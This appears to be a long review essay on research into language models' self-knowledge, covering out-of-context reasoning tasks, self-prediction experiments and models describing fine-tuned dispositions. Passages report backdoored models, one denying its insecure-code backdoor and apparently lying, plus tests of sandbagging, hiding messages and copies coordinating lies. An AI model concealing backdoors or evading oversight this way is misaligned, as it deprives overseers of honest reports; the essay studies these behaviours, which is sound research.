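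To check whether the model was only recognising functions it had met often, the team repeated the experiment with constants drawn from between −1,000 and 1,000, and the model did well even on x + 883. In the 2024 interview, the host put to Evans a related objection that Steven Byrnes had raised on the forum LessWrong. Byrnes argued that the model already has a concept of, say, 3x + 1, so fine-tuning may only connect a new name to that concept. Evans replied that the models had learned a wide range of functions, but he agreed that this could be part of the explanation and mentioned very preliminary evidence for it from a simpler task. If Byrnes is right, "reasoning" overstates what the model does, and models should find it much harder to infer something for which they have no concept. Evans proposed testing this by first training a model to predict some complicated function, then checking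 whether it could learn and describe that function more easily under a new name.

In Parity Learning, eight variables are each 0 or 1, and every document states whether the sum of four, five or six of them is even or odd. After training on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 assigned 80% probability to the correct values when asked for them directly. It could also use the values in other Python programs, for example to decide which of two words to print.

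This is weaker evidence than Coins that models combine documents. The program that wrote the documents could choose the same variable more than once, and a variable that appears twice in a sum doesn't affect whether the total is odd. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. If the three lengths are equally common, about 6% of the documents reduce to a single variable in this way, so its value can be worked out from one document alone.

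### What stronger models and longer prompts add

The team also fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, even though the team had chosen the training settings to suit GPT-3.5. On Locations, this was partly because GPT-4 learned the distances better, with a typical error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its higher scores must have come from inferring more from what it had learned.

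Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the two models differ, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing them. The only comparison within one model family tested the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights on Parity Learning. The smaller version was better at stating the variables' values, and the larger one was better at two of the tasks that required using them.

To test whether a model would do as well if it could see the documents while answering, the team put up to 200 relevant training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, again without allowing written reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. It still beat the baselines on Functions and Mixture of Functions, but essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. A lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because a few dozen distances are plenty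 to locate a city, 200 flips are enough to tell the two coins apart with 95% confidence, and 200 documents helped little or no more than 10 did.

Treutlein and colleagues warn that this does not show a general advantage of fine-tuning. They chose the tasks to show that out-of-context reasoning can work, and they made no special effort to help the model learn from the prompt. Letting the model write out its reasoning would probably have changed the result on a puzzle like Parity Learning. On Locations, GPT-4o, a later model, did better from the prompt than GPT-3.5 but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

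The team thinks that the models worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning, because a model that can't find Paris from 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to find it by silently recalling the same distances when someone asks. This argument applies best to GPT-3.5, since newer models can extract more from a prompt, but even they have limits. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), the prompt contains a random walk through words with a hidden arrangement, such as a line, and the model has to use that arrangement on a new task. Many of the frontier models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better than the openly available ones, but they did not fully solve the task.

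### Mixture of Functions: a hidden fact without a name

In four of the five tasks, the hidden fact is about something with a name, such as City 50337 or KLS, but in the Mixture of Functions task it is about something unnamed. A name may have made the other four tasks easier, because it signals that there is something to learn about and gives the model something to associate with what it learns.

For each fine-tuned model, the team picked two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing by 2), and x/2 rounded down. If they picked x − 1 and 3x, one document might contain an instruction to map the input to the output, followed by the pairs (76, 75), (45, 44) and (−19, −20). Another might list (−26, −78), (−96, −288) and (93, 279). The program chose one of the two functions at random for each document and used it for all three pairs. The documents never mention functions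 or indicate that there are two.

Nothing before the first input in a document indicates which function applies, so the model's best strategy for 76 is to answer 75 half the time and 228 the other half. The models learned to do this almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, the model itself either subtracts one or triples the input, so the hidden fact is also a regularity in the model's own outputs.

To test whether the model could say so, the team showed it three inputs with the outputs blacked out and asked which of the five functions "I" could have chosen. An answer counted only if it included both of the right functions and no others, so two random picks would be right one time in ten. GPT-3.5 did poorly, but better than a baseline that measured how often models chose that pair anyway. It also beat its baseline when asked how many functions there were and what the largest or smallest possible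 output was for a given input. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 overall.

Of the 2024 experiments on hidden facts, this one comes closest to having a model describe its own disposition. Its design is much like the one Betley and colleagues used in 2025, but with numbers instead of risky and safe bets.

But the "I" in these questions is the user, who has supposedly chosen a function, so a correct answer describes the rules of a game rather than the model's character. An overview in *Connecting the Dots* gives an example that asks the model to list the functions "you" could compute, but the prompts in the appendix use "I". The blacked-out document also reminded the model of its training. As Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, what the model learned could still be tied to that format. A model that describes itself as a risk-taker in an ordinary conversation has no such reminder.

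The task also can't show how the model reached its answer. The model may have inferred the two functions during fine-tuning, as it presumably inferred that City 50337 was Paris. Or it may have computed what it would reply to the input 76, without writing it out, and picked the functions that fit, which would be closer to introspection.

Treutlein and colleagues say they designed the task to find out whether models need a variable name, and they do not connect it with self-description. Evans gave the same reason for the design in the interview two months later. He called the results "not that impressive" and said the purpose was to rule out some theories about how the inference works.

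*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later classed *Connecting the Dots* and the experiments on self-described behaviour together as inductive out-of-context reasoning, and Evans's 2026 primer lists "inductive function learning" and "inductive persona learning" one after the other. Neither singles out Mixture of Functions, so calling it a forerunner is a judgment made in hindsight. The overlap in researchers is better documented. Betley ran the Coins experiments, and Evans, who also worked on the 2025 study of self-described behaviour, had the original idea for *Connecting the Dots*.

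### Open questions and later evidence

Evans recalled asking various alignment researchers before the experiments whether models could do this. For most of the results, they had said no. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer anything dangerous in this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning than finding a city or a function. In real training data, the relevant documents are also scattered among countless irrelevant ones, though the variety of the data might help a model to generalise.

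They proposed that further research use tasks that are more realistic and more relevant to safety, carefully study how the ability changes with model size, and examine how models learn and store the hidden fact.

In 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reused the Locations and Functions tasks to study how models infer hidden facts. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* trains only the representations of new tokens, which fits the guess that the model uses a name like City 50337 to store what it infers. That guess can't explain Mixture of Functions, because that task has no such name.

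Later work used more realistic tasks, with personas in place of cities and coins. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on personal details that were each harmless but together fitted a particular historical figure. The models began to behave like that figure. This kind of inference therefore extends well beyond arithmetic, and it can change how a model acts as well as what it can say. Pretraining probably helps, since it already covers the figure, much as it covers Paris.

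It is much less clear how the ability depends on model size. In 2024, Evans expected larger models to understand everything better, including complicated functions and biology, but guessed that future models might not be much better at these specific tasks. The 2025 studies used different tasks, so comparing their results with the 56% on Locations wouldn't reveal a trend.

Greater ability alone may not make this kind of inference reliable. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), which tested five language models, argues that the same mechanism produces both correct and false conclusions. A model that learns a new fact in fine-tuning associates it with other concepts and draws conclusions from the association. These conclusions are right if the concepts are causally related, but the model draws them even when the concepts are not. The paper did not test inference from many scattered examples,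 but if its result carries over to self-description, a model fine-tuned on risky bets might correctly call itself a risk-taker and also claim other traits that it merely associates with risk-taking.

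## 2024: Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Any capable model trained on the same distances has a fair chance of working out that City 50337 is Paris, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often did. In October 2024, Binder and colleagues looked instead for facts about a model that the model itself can report but a second model cannot, even when the second model has been trained on records of the first model's behaviour. They drew on two earlier lines of research, on whether models can tell which questions they will answer correctly and on whether training could make a model's statements about its inner states trustworthy.

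### Knowing which questions one can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. In one method, a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is true. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But Kadavath and colleagues point out that whether an answer is true is still a question about the world. For example, whether George Washington was the first president doesn't depend on which model said so.

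In the other method, before answering a question, the model estimates the probability that it knows the answer, which the team calls P(IK), for "I know". It gives this estimate as a number through an extra output that the team added to the network. To train this ability, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times at a temperature of 1. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, they added the question to the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know".

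The team scored the estimates by the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher estimate than one it can't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on trivia, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. With no further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and just over 0.6 on maths word problems and on completing stories. The estimates also changed when the prompt included relevant information. When the team asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%.

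None of this shows that the model's estimates depend on what it knows in particular. Some questions are hard for every model, so a model that can recognise obscure questions will often be right about which ones it can't answer. Kadavath and colleagues tried to address this with two 12-billion-weight models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. On the 650 trivia test questions that only A could answer, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B could answer, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. General difficulty can't explain why each model was more confident than the other on the questions that it alone could answer, but the differences were small.

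The team then trained two copies of each model, one to predict that model's own successes and one to predict the other's. The copy of B predicted B's successes better than the copy of A did, scoring 0.872 against 0.846, but both scored 0.863 when predicting A's. The two models shared an architecture and part of their data, which may be why neither contained much useful information that the other lacked. Binder and colleagues, who call this line of research the closest to their own, used the same kind of comparison two years later but deliberately chose pairs of models that behave differently.

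A model may not be drawing on its own knowledge even when it estimates that knowledge better than another model can. Lindsey cites a case study in which he and others traced how a model distinguishes the people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The mechanism behind this judgment seemed to operate separately from those that retrieve facts, so the judgment could be right even if the model retrieved none of the facts.

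### Training on questions with known answers

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, more ambitiously proposed using models' self-reports to help assess whether they have moral status. A being has moral status if it deserves moral consideration for its own sake, as most people think a dog does. We usually find out whether other people are in pain by asking them, but a language model's answer is poor evidence. The model has learned from many human descriptions of pain, and its developers may have rewarded it for claiming or denying feelings.

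They propose training a model on many kinds of questions about itself that researchers can check, hoping it will learn to answer from its internal states and keep doing so on questions that nobody can check. Their examples include whether the model knows the answer to a question, whether it wrote a given text, which part of the input most influenced its answer, and "What would your response to question Q be?" Researchers would leave whole categories of questions out of the training and test the model on those. If the model learned to apply the concept of uncertainty to itself, and could then apply other concepts to itself without practice, it might also be able to apply "pain" and "desire" to itself.

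Perez and Long recommend filtering the training data and limiting written reasoning to keep the model from repeating what it has read or observing its own answers. As a control, they also suggest training one copy of the model to answer questions such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and another to answer the same questions without "your". If the first copy is then more likely to say that it has desires, the difference shows how much the introspective training contributed to that answer.

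They acknowledge that introspective training might create the consciousness it was supposed to detect. On some theories, a system becomes conscious by representing its own internal states, and the training could teach a model to do that. If the trained model then reported being conscious, the report would reveal little about whether it was conscious before training. A report that it was not conscious would still be informative, since on those theories the training could only have made consciousness more likely.

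Perez and Long ran no experiments for their 2023 paper, but both co-wrote *Looking Inward* in 2024. Perez, who had also worked on the 2022 calibration study, helped to initiate the project, and Long helped with its definitions. The experiments use one question from the 2023 list, what the model's response would be, but the control is a different model instead of a copy of the same one.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

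In July 2024, three months before the paper by Binder and colleagues, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Mikita Balesni and Evans worked on both the dataset and *Taken out of context*, which had called for tests of more components of situational awareness.

Some of the tasks require a model to predict or recognise its own behaviour, and Lindsey summarises the results. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well at predicting their own output for a hypothetical prompt. Every model scored only marginally above chance at predicting which of two rules it would follow in a situation where both applied equally well. Results were mixed when models had to recognise their own text, though some were clearly better than chance.

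The scores are useful for tracking a model's overall self-knowledge, but separating the sources of that knowledge requires comparing the model with another predictor that has access to only some of them.

### A definition that involves a second model

Binder and colleagues built that comparison into their definition. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it meets two conditions:

1. M1 reports the fact correctly when someone asks.
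2. A stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and gets the same question, does not report it.

The statement "the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" meets the first condition but not the second, because many other models would give the same answer. It still resembles the facts about a model's own output that the experiments use.

The second condition also excludes out-of-context reasoning, as in the case of City 50337, because the training data must not imply an introspective fact, either logically or probabilistically. The definition only makes sense if "derive" means working something out from the data, as a reader would. Training gave the model its habits, so anyone who repeated the entire process would get a similar model and could learn about those habits by watching what it does.

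Nobody could apply the definition literally to a commercial model, because M2 would need all of M1's training data. In the experiments, M2 gets thousands of examples of M1's behaviour, which the team assumes are roughly as good as the training data for this purpose. Much of the later disagreement about the results concerns what M2 lacks.

### Asking for a property of the answer

Researchers can easily check a model's prediction of its own behaviour by running the model. The team asked models to predict some property of their answer to a prompt, rather than the answer itself. A model asked "What would your output be for this prompt?" could ignore the question and respond to the prompt as usual, and it would always be right.

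| Property | Prompt | The model's answer | Question about the answer | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second character | Complete "Early in 1931, the" | "Kingdom of Nejd" | What is its second character? | i |
| Even or odd | Continue 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Is it even or odd? | Even |
| Among options | A science question with options A to D | A | Would it have been B or D? | No |
| Ethical stance | Should we raise our prices? | Yes | Did you choose the more wealth-seeking option? | Yes |

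The model had to reply to the question about its answer without first writing the answer or using a chain of thought. For example, it could not write "Kingdom of Nejd" and then read off the second letter.

The experiment used six kinds of prompts for training, including unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, lists of countries and choices between gaining power and holding back. It used six others for testing, including unfinished stories and lists of animals. The properties to predict stayed the same, so a model might train on predicting the second character of Wikipedia completions and then be tested on the second character of animal names. This keeps it from succeeding by memorising answers, although the test tasks are still similar to the training tasks.

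Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training on about 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of that increase is probably unrelated to self-knowledge, because untrained models refused or otherwise failed to answer properly about half of the hypothetical questions, and the scoring counted each failure as a wrong prediction. This doesn't affect the main experiment, which compares only trained models.

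### The cross-prediction test

The main experiment, with Llama 3.1 70B as the model to predict and GPT-4o as the outsider, had four steps:

1. The team recorded Llama's answers to the training prompts and fine-tuned Llama to predict their properties. The result is M1.
2. Fine-tuning had slightly changed how the model answers, so the team recorded M1's answers afresh.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the properties of M1's answers, with the same number and mix of examples. The result is M2.
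4. They asked both models about M1's answers to the new kinds of prompts, and compared the predictions with what M1 really answered at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token.

The second step should slightly favour M2, because M2 learns from the behaviour it will have to predict, while M1 learned from Llama's behaviour before the change.

Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so it should have been more accurate if only the records of Llama's behavior mattered. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. A difference in skill can't explain both results, because each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did.

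Giving the outside model more examples did not close the gap. The team varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. This is a little higher than in the main comparison but far below Llama's 48.5% accuracy in predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 levelled off at about 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

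GPT-3.5 was the exception, because its advantage over other models was only 0.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant but too small to matter. It had no advantage on the kinds of prompts that the team had used in training, where the other models kept theirs. Even the successful models have limited self-knowledge, because they were wrong about their own answers roughly half of the time.

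### Predicting how often, and not only what

At a temperature above zero, a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time. If the model's predictions of its second character are well calibrated, it should also predict "a" 70% of the time.

Binder and colleagues tested this by sampling answers and predictions 20 times for each prompt and averaging the gap between the two sets of frequencies. The figures they report in the text are for Llama 70B and second characters in lists of animals. Its average gap was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. The average gap for cross-trained predictions was 21.3 points. Binder and colleagues do not specify whether this figure is for GPT-4o predicting Llama or Llama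 predicting GPT-4o.

The training examples contained only each prompt's most likely answer, not its probability or the second most likely answer. Yet the models' self-predictions were also well calibrated for their second and third most likely answers. An outsider could learn from the training examples which animals Llama tends to name, but would have trouble learning how close it came to answering "bear". Calibration therefore seems to be better evidence than accuracy that the models used something beyond the training examples. This evidence is narrower, though, because GPT-4o showed the calibration advantage on all four properties that the team plotted, but Llama showed it clearly only for the first word and the second character, and not for ethical stance or for which options it would choose.

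### After a change in behaviour

If self-prediction training only teaches a model a set of facts about itself, those facts should go out of date when the model changes. To test this, the team took the GPT-4o model that could already predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. None of these examples included a prediction task. The aim was to change the model's behaviour in some sensible way, whether or not it ended up like Claude.

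If such a model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", the correct second character has changed from "o" to "h". On held-out prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

The team tested whether this result arose only because fine-tuning had made the model's answers more uniform, and so easier to guess. They chose prompts for which guessing the most common answer would work equally well for the old and new behaviour. The predictions still fitted the new behaviour better, so they seem to depend, at least partly, on whatever in the network now produces the answers.

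But the dependence is weak, because the model was still wrong about its new behaviour almost two thirds of the time. Models trained on more of Claude's answers lost the ability to predict themselves, though early tests suggested that including some self-prediction examples would help preserve it. The experiment also had no M2, so it did not test whether another model could predict the change. The team argues, plausibly, that another model with the same training data would be unlikely to change in the same way.

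### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model finds the second letter of an answer it has not written by carrying out two steps within a single forward pass, which they call self-simulation. If the hypothetical prompt is "Near the summits of Mount", some layers compute what the model would say next, "Fuji", and later layers extract the "u". The question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize also involves an unwritten intermediate result, but there it is a year instead of the model's own next word.

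Self-simulation would explain the calibration results, because a network that predicts the next word computes a probability for every candidate, and later layers could use all of these probabilities. The team thinks something similar might explain the earlier findings on whether models know what they know. A model might compute possible answers to a trivia question without writing them out, then convert the probability of the best answer into a statement of confidence.

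It would also explain why models failed on long answers. One forward pass produces a single token, so to predict the name of the main character in a 500-word story, a model would have to compose the story silently up to the point where the name appears. In early experiments, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the character's name, how many words they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. GPT-4o failed to predict even the third word of its response. The explanation also fits GPT-3.5's poor results, if that model was too weak to do both steps without writing.

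All of this is speculation after the fact, since the experiments measured only behaviour. The team left it to others to look for the two steps inside models with public weights, such as Llama. They also left open whether a chain of thought would help, though a model could then read the answer it had already written.

### Where the advantage disappeared

Many models abandon a correct answer if the user merely asks "Are you sure?", which is one form of sycophancy. After training on its own reactions, Llama 70B predicted whether it would change its answer with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, after training on Llama's reactions, predicted them with 76.5% accuracy, so another model could learn to predict Llama's reactions at least as well as Llama could. Perhaps the tendency to give in follows a pattern that is easy to see in examples, or perhaps Llama couldn't simulate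 its answer, the user's challenge and its own reaction all at once. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The team also tested whether self-prediction training improved other kinds of self-knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn them without introspection. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the original GPT-4o scored 47%, the comparison model 49%, and the model trained on self-prediction 48%. Self-prediction training clearly raised the score on only one task, from 26% to 41%, while the comparison model stayed at 26%. In that task, the model has to predict its own tokens, which is almost what it was trained to do.

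The team also tested abilities that would make a model harder to oversee. Two copies of a model that can each predict what the other would say could tell the same lie without communicating, and a model that can predict how it would interpret a text could hide messages in it for itself. The team found no clear improvement in coordinating between copies, hiding messages or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

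The lack of consistent transfer is mildly reassuring about safety but discouraging for the proposal by Perez and Long, which depends on self-knowledge carrying over from questions with known answers to quite different ones. It doesn't refute the proposal, which called for training on a broad variety of questions, because Binder and colleagues trained their models on only one kind, about short hypothetical answers. Binder's team thought their results made it more plausible that larger models and better fine-tuning could someday make self-reports useful for questions about moral status. Still, one would expect success on one kind of question without consistent transfer to others if the model had learned a specific skill.

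The skill itself has no practical use, as the team admits, because anyone who wants the second letter of a model's answer can ask for the answer.

### From advantage to introspection

Binder and colleagues considered several ways in which M1 could win without introspection:

- M1's behaviour might follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item of a list. But a capable outsider would learn the same rule from the examples, and M1 would have no advantage.
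- Self-prediction training might make a model more predictable without improving its predictions. The team resampled the prompts so that the answers varied equally before and after training, and the results held.
- M1 might have memorised facts about itself before the experiment began. But its poor performance before training gives little sign of that, and training on itself improved its accuracy much more than cross-training improved the outsider's.

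Together with the test of more training data, these checks make a good case that M1 had something the outsider lacked, but they do not establish what it was. Llama already contains everything that makes it answer "Fuji" and only has to learn to give the second letter instead. GPT-4o has to learn Llama's habits from examples, many of which include only a single letter of an answer or a yes or no about it, and then guess what Llama would say to new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o would probably predict Llama less accurately than Llama predicts itself even if Llama represented nothing about itself.

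People have the same kind of advantage. A native English speaker who sees an invented noun can say what its plural sounds like, and would probably predict their own answer better than a foreign linguist working from a large collection of their sentences. The speaker forms the plural silently, using a command of the language that no outsider can use. This doesn't require the speaker to be aware of how that command works.

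Lindsey interprets the results similarly. He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. Self-simulation, if it is the right explanation, supports his view. Suppose someone asks Llama for the second letter of the word that best completes "Near the summits of Mount". This question doesn't mention Llama, but the same two steps would answer it. The word "your" in "your response" may therefore make no difference in the experiment, and a model could pass without representing the fact that "Fuji" is what it, in particular, would say.

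Lindsey also finds the definition too weak because it does not exclude conclusions that M1 reaches by reading what it has just written. This is a flaw in the definition more than in the experiments, where the model has to reply at once and has no earlier answer to read.

His other objection applies to the experiments too. They are about facts of the form "in situation X, I would respond with Y", and he would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states. He prefers to call the ability that Binder and colleagues found "self-modeling", "self-knowledge" or "self-simulation". The dispute is partly about words, and he grants that their usage is not unreasonable, but the distinction matters for what developers could do with the ability. They would like to ask a model what goals it has or why it made a decision. A model that can only simulate its own behaviour could tell them what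 it would do in a situation they describe, but they could also find that out by testing it in that situation. They would still have to think of a situation that would reveal a hidden goal.

A model's advantage in predicting itself might also come from the similarity between the predictor and the model it predicts, as Song and colleagues argued in 2025 when they ran their own comparisons. In the 2024 experiments, the other model always had different training, so the results cannot show whether the advantage requires being the same model or only a very similar one. The experiments are therefore good evidence of privileged access if the term means only that Llama could use information that GPT-4o could not get from the records, but much weaker evidence that a model observes its own states.

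Binder and colleagues raised a related limit in a footnote, which is that models might predict their behaviour in specific situations yet be unable to use introspection to state their more general objectives. For example, a model could correctly predict that it would take each of a hundred risky bets without being able to say that it likes risk. James Chua and Evans, who both worked on *Looking Inward*, also co-wrote the study that asked models for such general descriptions three months later.

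## 2025–2026: Models that describe dispositions they were fine-tuned to have

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models can sometimes name their own general tendencies without being trained to do so. They fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on examples of a behaviour and then asked the models to describe themselves.

The best-known dataset contains only risky choices and no word for risk. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the example of choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. Fine-tuning made the model more willing to gamble, and when the researchers asked how it made decisions, it used words such as "bold" and "risk-seeking". Another dataset pairs coding requests with replies that contain security flaws and no warning about them. Evans recalled on the podcast AXRP (2025) that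 a model fine-tuned on this dataset would list vulnerable code among its limitations and sometimes name particular flaws.

The researchers call this ability behavioral self-awareness. The models in *Looking Inward* needed training on thousands of examples to predict their own behavior well, but the models in this study had no training in describing themselves.

### The model's own policy as the hidden fact

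On AXRP, Evans described the study as a follow-up to *Connecting the Dots*. The hidden fact is now the model's own policy (the rule by which it chooses) instead of a city or a function. The model has to infer it from many training examples, so this is again inductive out-of-context reasoning.

One risky choice is weak evidence of the rule, because both options in the example above are worth $50 on average and someone with no preference might pick either. But someone choosing between them at random would gamble 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. A few dozen examples therefore make the pattern obvious, whereas the Coins task required the model to combine more than a hundred flips. The harder part for the model is probably describing the pattern in words and applying that description to itself.

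The result doesn't count as introspection under the definition in *Looking Inward* because, as Evans pointed out, another model that read the training data could easily say that a model trained on it would take risks. He added that nobody really knows whether the ability is introspective in that sense. One experiment in the study might bear on this, but he called its results "a bit equivocal".

A model whose answer fails this definition might still have either inferred the answer from the data or read it from its internal state. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) add a simpler possibility, that fine-tuning a model to take risks also teaches it to call itself a risk-taker.

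### The assistant and Alice

A language model can write in the voice of many characters, including the helpful assistant, Elon Musk and a user's friend Alice. A model that confuses these characters can hardly be said to know about itself. Evans reported this confusion in a model trained only on the assistant's risky choices. The model called itself a risk-taker, but it also tended to describe Alice as one, though it had no information about her.

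The researchers then trained models on several characters, some of them cautious. The models distinguished between the characters. They described themselves as risk-taking when a question used the word "you", but they described a character named Alice as cautious if she had behaved that way in training.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this had anything to do with introspection. He argued that a model could presumably also learn to take risks when a prompt mentions red and avoid them when it mentions blue, and that "you" and "Alice" might work the same way. Evans broadly agreed that the model learns whatever structure helps it predict the data, and that the core idea is the same as in *Connecting the Dots*. He thought the new study mattered more because it concerns values and goals, which developers would like models to disclose.

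The experiment addresses one gap in the 2023 chatbot tests: the prompt had to name Pangolin, whereas here the word "you" is enough for the model to pick out the right description. But chat models have already had a lot of training in which "you" means the assistant, so the fine-tuning only had to add a trait to a character the model had already learned.

### Asking about backdoors

It would be especially useful if a model could report a backdoor, a change in behaviour triggered by an arbitrary feature of the prompt. In one test, the researchers trained a model to gamble when the user opened with a greeting and to play safe otherwise. They then asked the model whether its behaviour depended significantly on an incidental feature of the prompt, and measured the probability it gave to "yes".

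The researchers also trained control models on nearly the same data, but with greetings placed at random so that they were unrelated to the choices. They repeated the fine-tuning several times because even changing the order of the examples could significantly change the answers. On average, the models with backdoors gave "yes" a higher probability than the controls did.

The control is good because both kinds of model saw greetings, safe choices and risky choices. But the difference was small, and Evans could imagine it disappearing if the researchers changed the set-up or the wording. He also acknowledged that the changes involved in learning a backdoor might happen to make a model more likely to answer "yes" without the model recognising that it has a backdoor.

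A model with a backdoor for insecure code, by contrast, tended to deny having it. When the researchers threatened it with a severe penalty for lying, its answers changed. Evans took this as some evidence that the model had been lying, though he found the results confusing. Its answers were also generally more sensitive to the prompt than those of other models. Fine-tuning that makes a model deceptive may also make its reports about that fine-tuning less honest, which is a problem for safety.

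### Matching behaviour to a description

In August 2025, *Out-of-Context Abduction* combined two kinds of information that earlier work had given models separately: descriptions of chatbots such as Pangolin, as in the 2023 experiments, and examples of behaviour, as in Betley and colleagues' work. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation. For example, a model that has been told Pangolin answers in German and then sees German answers can infer that they probably come from Pangolin.

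The researchers, based mainly at Lancaster University, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Two of these, Pangolin and Albatross, came from the 2023 experiments, but Albatross now answered only "yes" or "no", and always wrongly. The third, Axolotl, was new and used words that begin with vowels. None of the training text showed a chatbot behaving in these ways.

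In the first experiment, the prompt contained examples of one chatbot's behaviour, presented as the model's own earlier replies, followed by questions such as "What is your name and how do you behave?" After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had done so 49% of the time with no examples in the prompt, so the German replies explain only part of that rate. They still clearly influenced the answer, although the prompt never mentioned Pangolin.

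GPT-4o did not manage this for Albatross or Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini failed on all three. After seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels, GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, as one would expect, because the prompt showed the behaviour but not the name.

In the second experiment, the researchers used the examples for training instead of putting them in the prompt. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, only one of which had already been trained on the descriptions of the chatbots. Over seven rounds, the share of vowel words in the training replies rose from just over 30% to more than 90%. The copy trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% vowel words after four rounds, while the other needed all seven. Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can therefore make that behaviour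 easier to train into it later. The two copies of GPT-4o mini did not differ significantly.

The evidence that the model also inferred it was becoming Axolotl is mixed. It gave this name more often in each of the first five rounds than before the training, but the rate peaked in the second round and then mostly declined. By the sixth round, the rate was below its starting point, although the model was using more vowel words than ever. The researchers suggest that later training may have made the model forget the descriptions. The model may also have said "Axolotl" rather than "Pangolin" because it had come to prefer words beginning with vowels. That can't be the whole explanation, because "Albatross" also begins with a vowel and became less common after the first round.

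These results come closer to situational awareness than the 2023 tests did. A model that had read about several AI systems would need this kind of inference to work out which one it was. But the evidence that a model can make this inference comes from one chatbot in the first experiment and, less clearly, one in the second.

### Reporting preferences as numbers

"Bold" is vague enough that a model has a fair chance of guessing it. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something too precise to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 invented agents, each of which always chose between two things of the same kind. For instance, an agent called Macbeth chose between condos, and one called Thor chose between refrigerators.

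The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. An agent chose the option with the higher total

ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅,

where each x is the option's value on an attribute, put on a common scale, and each ω is that attribute's weight. (These weights describe preferences and are unrelated to the weights of the neural network.) Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, so common sense was no help. The models trained on 50 choices per agent and never saw the numbers.

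The researchers then had the models make new choices on each agent's behalf and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates closely matched the original weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

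| Comparison with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

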